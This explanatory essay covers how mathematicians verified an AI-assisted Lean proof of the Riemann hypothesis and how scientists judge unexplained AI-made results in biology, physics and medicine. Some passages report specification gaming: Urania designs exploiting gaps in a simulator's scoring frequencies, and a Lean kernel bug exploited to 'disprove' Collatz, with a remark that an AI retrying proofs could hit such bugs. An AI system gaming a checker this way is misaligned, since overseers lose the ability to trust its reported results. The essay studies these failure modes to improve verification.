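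## Can a proof be trusted before anyone understands it?

Mathematicians can reasonably trust a proof that nobody understands if a computer has checked every step and people have checked what it proves. In November 2026 they did so with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, released it on the 20th as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper, and said that he did not yet understand all of it. The next day the groups that maintain Lean and its main library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

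### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, a programmer's word for a kind of data, such as a date or a whole number. A proof of the statement is a program whose output has that type. Lean and similar tools are based on this link between logic and programming, called the Curry–Howard correspondence (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

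The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* has a small example. The statement is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

p ∧ q → q ∧ p

The whole proof is

fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩

This function takes a pair containing hp, a proof of p, and hq, a proof of q, and swaps their order. The output must be a pair with a proof of q first, and hq is a proof of q, so the program has the right type. If the programmer forgot to swap them, Lean would reject the program for having a proof of p where a proof of q is required, much as a booking form rejects a name in the date box.

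Logicians call such a program a proof term. Long ones are tedious to write by hand, so people usually give Lean commands that build them. In the same example, the single command "grind" can replace the whole proof, because it makes Lean search for a proof term. Every proof term has to pass through the kernel, a small part of Lean that applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them. The search therefore doesn't have to be reliable, and neither does the person or AI model that wrote the command.

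Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one computer to check another's work is less circular than it sounds, because a language model is statistical and can be vague or wrong, whereas the kernel is a conventional program that follows rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

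Lean has needed this protection. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help, which Lean accepted. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that can never be true. A kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers say they released a fix an hour after he reported the bug (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

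A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, the manual from the non-profit that develops Lean, acknowledges that Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both. Independent kernels are therefore better protection against accidents than against someone looking for bugs. An AI system that keeps trying proofs until Lean accepts one might also stumble on a bug without anyone intending it.

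### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard had practice with enormous machine-made proofs. When Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines, he compiled the code himself, as The Next Web reports. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, he posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. In the summary by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, they are roughly these:

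1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Only people can judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and they do not always agree. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of elementary particles, exists in the mathematician's sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem specifically excludes. If he is right, the announcement is misleading even if all the code is valid.

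Code can also compile without proving the intended theorem. A programmer can use Lean's keyword "sorry" to leave a step unproved, or add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could even redefine a term such as "prime" so that a hard theorem becomes trivial. A program called comparator guards against this by comparing the theorem in the code with a separate copy of the statement. Its "paranoid" mode runs several kernels. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run these tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

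### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The estimate is off by 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

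In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. A complex number has two parts, so you can picture it as a point on a flat map. The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero the first part of s, called its real part, is exactly ½. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed this by computer for trillions of zeros in a 2021 paper, according to Hindustan Times, but there are infinitely many.

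Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions describe the primes that fit a pattern, such as those ending in 7.

### One day of checking

The statement was easy to check because people had written it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before anyone had a proof. The definition, called RiemannHypothesis, takes only a few lines once you have the zeta function. It states that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition carefully.

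By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the code, and all of them got the same export, a file that contains the raw proof terms and no commands that could interfere with a checker. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), independently rebuilt the code on a machine with no network connection and reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export exactly.

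To check whether Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement or an altered version, the Lean and Mathlib communities copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, both showed that the theorem matched. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes a scan of all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

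Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, also ran every file through Lean's own kernel and then used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Neither check found an error. On Sutherland's machine, nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Another kernel, lean4lean, at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised it.

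Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, are the best protection so far against the kind of bug that Kumar exploited. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. Somebody still has to check that proof and run the program on a working computer, but a mistake there would have to coincide with mistakes in several other kernels for a false theorem to get through.

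Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is a slight weakness because Claude also wrote the proof. But he published his scripts and a dated log so others could repeat the work, and Sutherland and others got the same results.

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. It could also fail if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, because the theorem would then be about something else. Sutherland tested for this by trying to derive another statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Others have since used a computer to verify some of the hypothesis's consequences for the primes, which would probably have exposed a bad definition.

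So there is little room for doubt. James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture needed four years to reach 99 per cent. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide, because its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

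Most mathematicians have accepted all this on the word of others, as J. J. Thomson accepted the eclipse results from Dyson and Eddington. A sceptic in 1919 had to wait for another eclipse to check those results, but one in 2026 could download the files and run a checker, given a computer powerful enough to compile 17 million lines. People still have to understand the statement being proved and the checker's kernel, but both are short enough to read.

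### How the argument seems to work

Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps between 6 October and 16 November. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the footnote. Any outline of the argument is therefore provisional, but the general idea is clear enough to describe.

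It starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for a simpler problem of the same kind. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation rather than primes, working in a number system with only q elements (the hours on a clock face form a system with 12). The equation should have about q solutions, and the question is how far the true count can be from q.

Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so several times over. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at x = 3. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even when you count the repeats, so if each solution counts m times, the number of solutions is at most the degree divided by m. A larger m makes this limit tighter, but it also forces up the degree. Leaving out constants, the possible error in the count comes to about

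q/m + m

When q is 10,000, this is 1,010 if m is 10, 200 if m is 100, and 1,010 again if m is 1,000. The best choice is m = √q, which makes the error about the size of √q too. The Riemann hypothesis sets the same kind of limit for the primes.

This method is hard to apply to the primes because Stepanov used calculus to show that a zero repeats. A polynomial has a double zero at a point if the polynomial and its derivative are both zero there, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift standing in for repetition. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge thought this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he added, "what else could it be?" If a lift takes the place of a repeated zero, Stepanov's calculation would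 lead you to expect √X. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the letter at length.

Rubinstein has since explained the argument in 15 steps. According to the Czech site Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if you can show that it is smaller than 1,000, it must be zero. In the proof, this kind of conflict between divisibility and size eventually leads to the exponent ½. The objects come from theta functions and elliptic curves with extra symmetries.

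Someone who follows this much can see why a square root appears, but not why theta lifts are a good substitute for derivatives, which is the new part of the proof. By de Regt's test, she understands less of this proof than a reader of Lei and Ren understands of the Navier–Stokes blowup. The details will also be hard to learn. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

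### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Three AI-assisted results came out on 20 November, and Tao ranked them by how far people had digested them. The proof of a claimed blowup for the unforced Euler equations was readable. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof was the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two much shorter versions of the Riemann code. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant for readers. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein ran the compact version through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. His computers did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates the code during this test, but Sutherland repeated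 the test with the sandbox and got the same result.

Reading the original 17 million lines at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years without a day off. The readable version would take 52 days and the compact one 13. The theorems did not get easier in those five days, so the length of the first version was a poor measure of their difficulty. Alpöge acknowledges that much of his code was unnecessary.

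In his announcement he said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said on X that this had been a joke and apologised for the reactions (Techno-Science, 2026). The code was real, and the joke did not affect the checks.

Lines of Lean are hard to convert into pages. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines. That is around 2,100 lines a page. At that rate, Alpöge's original code would be about 8,300 pages and Sernau's compact version about 36. Rubinstein's unfinished explanation is already 265 pages.

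Shorter code can even be harder to learn from. "Grind" is shorter than the proof it replaces, but a reader who sees only that word does not learn how the proof works. Sernau's team presumably had this in mind when they made the readable version about four times as long as the compact one.

### Explaining it to people

Rubinstein posted the first version of his explanation on 21 November and the second a day later. The explanation, which he wrote with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, covers only the original hypothesis, for the zeta function. The draft derives the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, and it proves the estimates using published theorems.

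The main inequality limits a weighted sum over prime powers, meaning numbers such as 7, 8 and 9 that have only one prime factor, however often it repeats. In the usual weighting, each power of a prime p counts as log p. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is

3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.83

The sum up to x should be close to x, and the Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the difference is never much more than √x. A strong enough bound on a sum of this kind is therefore most of what a proof of the hypothesis needs.

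Rubinstein's draft reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of traditional number theory, but proves none of them outright. Lean has confirmed the theorem, so the hypotheses mark the places where nobody has yet written a human-readable argument. The draft also works through the simplest case in full, a figure-eight curve, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. A number theorist could use it to choose a part to study, but could not yet learn the whole proof from it.

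Two longer accounts had appeared by the start of December. A project called rh-lean-roadmap published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared 1,155. Both let a reader follow the argument step by step and compare it with the code. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has completed an independent review of either.

Formally checking a proof can help people understand it if they do the checking themselves. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". Slides by Lean FRO (2026) describe how Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze said that Lean had helped them find their way through it. They had to think about each step to write it in Lean. Claude wrote the code for the Riemann proof, so no person had to think through the steps that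 way, and the people who now want to understand the proof are starting from the finished code.

On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An outside check the next day found that the code compiles and depends on three extra axioms, which the company had declared. These axioms stand for theorems from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match exactly. The extension is weaker evidence of human understanding than Taylor's extension of Wiles's method, because Axiom Math uses AI agents to write its proofs, and those agents may have extended the method.

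### When the code and the paper differ

A Lean check gives no guarantee about a paper that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. To prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, you can factor it as (x − 1)²(x + 1), where neither factor can be negative. They wrote a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. This equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When they gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have believed the faulty argument.

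They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes blowup. One step in the paper is to show that an operation on a smooth function cannot make it much rougher. The paper measures roughness by derivatives, which describe how fast the function changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. It claims that limits on the first m + 4 derivatives of the original function are enough to limit the first m derivatives of the result. The corresponding Lean theorem needs limits on the first m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different bounds on the effect of the pressure, and these are hard to compare.

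The extra derivative probably does no harm, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem and the proof in the code, while the main support for the paper's proof comes from mathematicians such as Lei and Ren, who have worked through the paper.

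Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. They show that this is harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. But their claim is about all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with its code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the passage on derivatives, it found the discrepancy in less than three and a half minutes.

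Alpöge avoided a mismatch by not publishing a paper, but the expositions could introduce one. The people and AI systems writing them have to translate from Lean into ordinary mathematics, and they could make mistakes in that direction too. Readers would then learn a false explanation of a true theorem. Lean checks only the code, so someone who understood the mathematics would have to find the mistake.

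### A 940-page draft without AI

On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had reported problems they found in the proof with the help of AI models. Masullo called the paper incomplete and said that Alpöge's announcement had led him to release it despite the gaps.

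It is useful to compare how people could judge Masullo's rushed draft and Alpöge's finished proof, though it would be unfair to judge one against the other. The draft is in the language that number theorists use every day, but after months of reading, Conrad still had not settled whether it was right. The checks on Alpöge's code took a day, even though almost nobody could read it.

Masullo knows what each step in his draft was supposed to do, so he may be able to repair its problems, as Wiles did with his own proof. Even if he can't, other people may find some of his ideas useful. Alpöge, by contrast, might have had to ask Claude what had gone wrong if Lean had rejected his proof at a step he didn't understand.

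## What does replication show when nobody can explain a result?

Laboratory scientists have nothing like Lean, because no program can confirm by logic alone that an enzyme cuts DNA or that a drug is safe. They have to judge an unexplained result by testing what follows from it, as astronomers did with Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight. A successful test shows that the result holds under that test's conditions, but without an explanation it is hard to know which changes in those conditions would matter.

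Some physicists think such tests are enough. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow told Malone that being able to reproduce a model's results matters more than being able to interpret the model. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel thinks people could check even a fully automated scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Whether they are right depends on what counts as reproducing a result, because scientists use "replication" to mean at least three things.

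### Three things called replication

The easiest kind of replication is to rerun the same model on the same data. Getting the same answer rules out a copying error and shows that the result did not depend on a lucky random start. Even this can be difficult because, as Malone points out, it may require the model's architecture, its training conditions and the computers it ran on, as well as the code and data, and many companies do not share these.

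Repeating an experiment means following the same procedure, preferably in another laboratory. This guards against contaminated samples, flukes and fraud, but not against a mistake in the procedure. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. AI systems proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

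The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with several colleagues, argued the next year that none of the 41 was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms of two elements share the same positions at random, and that the software had misidentified these as new compounds in which each element occupies its own positions. If they are right, another laboratory with the same recipes and software would have made the same powders and given them the same wrong names.

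Testing the claim under new conditions means changing the sample, the place, the instrument or the question, and checking whether the claim still holds. Palgrave and Schoop's group found the problem this way, by analysing the same X-ray data differently. This kind of test rules out errors that depend on whatever was changed, but not errors that depend on something nobody thought to change.

### Predicting shapes that nobody has published

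Biologists have run unusually strict tests on new cases since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring the shape can take years, so many groups have tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Entrants see only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. This prevents entrants from adjusting their programs to fit the answers or leaving out their failures.

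The main score is an average of four percentages. After laying the predicted shape over the measured one as well as possible, the assessors find how much of the chain lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of an atom.) If the four figures are 70, 90, 96 and 100 per cent, the score is

(70 + 90 + 96 + 100)/4 = 89

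In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. Its median was still 87 on the hardest proteins, for which there was no similar known shape to use as a guide.

One of the proteins also provided a separate test. Andrei Lupas, a biologist at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, had collected X-ray data on it, but his group had failed for about ten years to work out its shape. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, they solved it in half an hour. A badly wrong shape would not have fitted the X-ray data.

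So biologists had good reason to trust AlphaFold's predictions before anyone could explain how it made them. But CASP tests only the final shape, not how the chain folds into it. Nearly all the proteins in the contest come from living things, so a high score is weaker evidence about proteins evolution would never have produced.

Success rates can also vary widely between cases even when the average is good. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets. Over 20 per cent of the designs worked, but the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across targets. A researcher with a sixteenth target could not tell from the average whether to expect many successes or none, and nobody has a theory that predicts the rate for a new target.

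### Detectors that exist only in a simulator

Physicists can't yet test the best-known machine-made designs in physics by experiment, because nobody has built them. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a program called Urania that searches for better ways to detect gravitational waves. The existing detectors, known as LIGO, send laser light back and forth along two four-kilometre arms and measure changes in arm length smaller than the width of a proton.

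Urania starts with a grid of adjustable mirrors and beamsplitters, which are partly reflecting mirrors that split a beam of light in two. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can turn one layout into another by small adjustments. It tries thousands of starting points, keeps the better designs and removes parts that do nothing. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found at least 50 layouts that were more sensitive in simulation than LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, even after the researchers had optimised Voyager's settings for the same task.

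The largest gain was in a design for studying what happens just after two neutron stars merge. It was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can see 4.1 times as far, and therefore searches a volume of space about 4.1³, or 69, times as large. (Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, the research group's own page, gives a figure of about 50.)

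At first the physicists could not understand the designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari calls the early ones "not comprehensible by people" and says that if a student had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous. The physicists took months to work out that one design sends the light round an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. The design probably uses a way of reducing noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried.

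The noise comes partly from the light itself. When the laser beam is slightly brighter, it pushes a mirror slightly harder, and the mirror's movement changes the light's arrival time. Fluctuations in brightness therefore cause matching fluctuations in timing, and a detector that measures the right combination of the two can cancel much of the noise.

Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in this way and tested part of one explanation. They thought a design for detecting supernovae worked by letting light push on two mirrors weighing only 10 grams each. When they made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, so that light could not move them, the signal was no longer amplified a thousandfold. This is good evidence that they understood why the design worked.

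To get a version of the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, though, the researchers gave up about half its sensitivity. By the same rule, the simpler version can observe only about an eighth of the volume of space.

All these gains are simulated. Rerunning the simulation can catch a calculation error, but Urania's designs could also exploit gaps in the simulator. Urania scored each design at 100 separate frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, it produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Such a design would get the same excellent score every time the test was rerun, but checking the frequencies in between would reveal the flaw.

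The researchers also found that the simplified versions of designs with very short cavities (the gaps between facing mirrors) would have far too much noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so they had to lengthen the shortest light paths from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise the designs again. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other problems that the simulation leaves out, such as heat in the wires that hold the mirrors and alignment errors. Some of the beamsplitters would have to be accurate to about 0.1 per cent. A working detector would be far better evidence than more simulations.

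Another of Mario Krenn's programs produced a design that did get built. It was for entanglement swapping, in which two particles of light that have never interacted come to share a single quantum state. The layout looked nothing like the standard one from 1993, and Krenn was sure it was wrong. His team then found that it used an idea from a different kind of experiment, and showed mathematically that it should work. According to Quanta Magazine, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University confirmed in December 2024 that it works. Krenn's team could already explain the design by then, so the experiment also tested their explanation.

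### Chips with no recognisable parts

Engineers can build and test a radio chip much more easily than a gravitational-wave detector. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues used a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip would handle radio waves, and a search program to try many patterns and keep the best. The method takes hours where human designers would need weeks, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. The layouts look like random blotches. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The group manufactured several of the designs, and they worked.

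There is fairly little here that people don't understand. The equations for radio waves date from the nineteenth century, and an engineer can use them to calculate what any given pattern will do. But she can't point to one part that filters the signal and another that splits it, as she could on a chip a person designed. If she needs the chip to work at a different frequency, she will probably have to run the search again because she doesn't know which part to change.

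A manufacturer can test every chip before selling it, and a faulty one costs little. For an isolated component, that may be enough reassurance. SciTechDaily reports that Sengupta wants to go on to design entire wireless chips this way. It will be harder to test those under every combination of signals and temperatures they might encounter, and harder to trace an unexplained failure.

### An enzyme system with no known function

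On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that nobody, including Claude, could explain. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

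According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for an unusual reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

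Anthropic named the system ART. The company's first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable like CRISPR, but nobody knows what it does in nature. The results appeared as a preprint, without peer review. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls them very interesting but says they neither demonstrate gene editing nor show how the system works, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

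Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had already found the same thing and shared its work with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

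Mestre acknowledges he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that its scientists gave the search more direction than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also affects how strong the evidence is. If Claude and the Copenhagen group found the pattern separately, each finding supports the other, but if Mestre's drafts reached Claude, there was only one finding. Mestre also says both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. A flaw in that data could have misled both, even if they worked separately.

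News reports up to 8 October do not mention any outside laboratory that had repeated Anthropic's experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so its work does not replicate the result. Other scientists can easily check that the repeats are in the DNA, but to find out what ART does, they will have to remove or change parts of it and see what happens to the virus and its host.

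### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine has relied on unexplained results for much longer. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes since the 1950s, and Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that scientists still do not fully understand how it works. But they have good evidence that it works. In a large British trial that reported in 1998, overweight patients who took metformin were 36 per cent less likely to die over about ten years than those whose main treatment was diet.

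The same trial shows how difficult it is to extend an unexplained result. In a second group, doctors added metformin to another diabetes drug, a sulphonylurea, and diabetes-related deaths were nearly twice as common as among patients who took the sulphonylurea alone. The numbers were small, and the difference may have been due to chance. If the investigators had understood well how metformin worked, they might have been able to predict whether the two drugs would interact badly, but without that understanding they needed more patients to find out.

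Aspirin went on sale in 1899. In 1971, John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, a group of chemical messengers. His discovery explained how one drug could ease pain, reduce fever and upset the stomach, effects that people had until then known only as separate facts.

Carter thinks metformin is a poor guide to AI-made science because it came out of a long series of human efforts, from herbal medicine through chemistry and animal studies to clinical trials. That history matters mostly because each step was another chance for the drug to fail. If an AI system proposed a drug and it passed the same trials, doctors would have much the same reason to prescribe it. But the precedent does not support trusting an unexplained drug or enzyme in the month it is announced.

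### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also pass many tests because of a pattern that its users would reject if they knew about it. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They trained the models on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. A neural network was among the most accurate.

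One of the other programs produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their death rate. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients that treatment.

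The researchers could not tell what the neural network had learned from the same records, and decided it was too risky to use. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues described a newer kind of model that was about as accurate but let people see the effect of each factor. The new model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but doctors could now find and remove it.

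Finding the problem required knowing why the asthma patients survived. Repeating the test on similar patients would not have exposed it, because the rule about asthma made the predictions more accurate. Testing the model at another hospital might not have helped either, since doctors there would probably also have treated asthma patients more urgently.

The errors that Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported in 2021 were easier to expose. They studied models built to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. These models had often learned from images of infected patients from one set of hospitals and images of other patients from another. On new images from the same sources, the models scored about 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On images from other hospitals, the score fell to roughly 0.7.

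The three researchers examined which parts of the images affected the output, helped by methods for looking inside a model. They found that the models relied partly on things unrelated to the lungs, such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, which differ from hospital to hospital. Swapping the letters between two images changed the models' predictions. Here too, the models would have passed a replication that used more images from the original hospitals.

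Newer and larger models have not removed this problem. In 2024 Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. Knees contain no plausible evidence of either, but the networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. They were probably picking up differences between the clinics, their machines and their patients. If the question had been about a disease, a score of 0.73 might have looked like a modest discovery.

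Even AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, has some of this weakness. It predicts how proteins bind other molecules, such as ATP, which carries energy in cells. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill took a protein that binds ATP and changed the amino acids that hold it in place. In one version they removed the parts that bind the ATP, and in another they filled the space with bulky amino acids. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still tended to put the ATP in its old position, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. The programs seem to have relied on the many similar proteins in their training data that had ATP in that position.

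Tests on more natural proteins would probably not have revealed this, because natural proteins that hold ATP have the amino acids needed to do it. Masters and his colleagues knew what to change because chemists already understand why ATP sticks where it does. Nobody yet understands ART well enough to design a similar test for it.

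## Can people learn what a machine has learned by looking inside it?

People have learned new things by looking inside trained models, but so far they have mostly found clues that someone still had to turn into an explanation. Where nobody did, it is often unclear what people learned. Researchers in interpretability, who study what a model represents and computes internally, have tried several ways to learn what a model has learned.

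### Teaching chess to grandmasters

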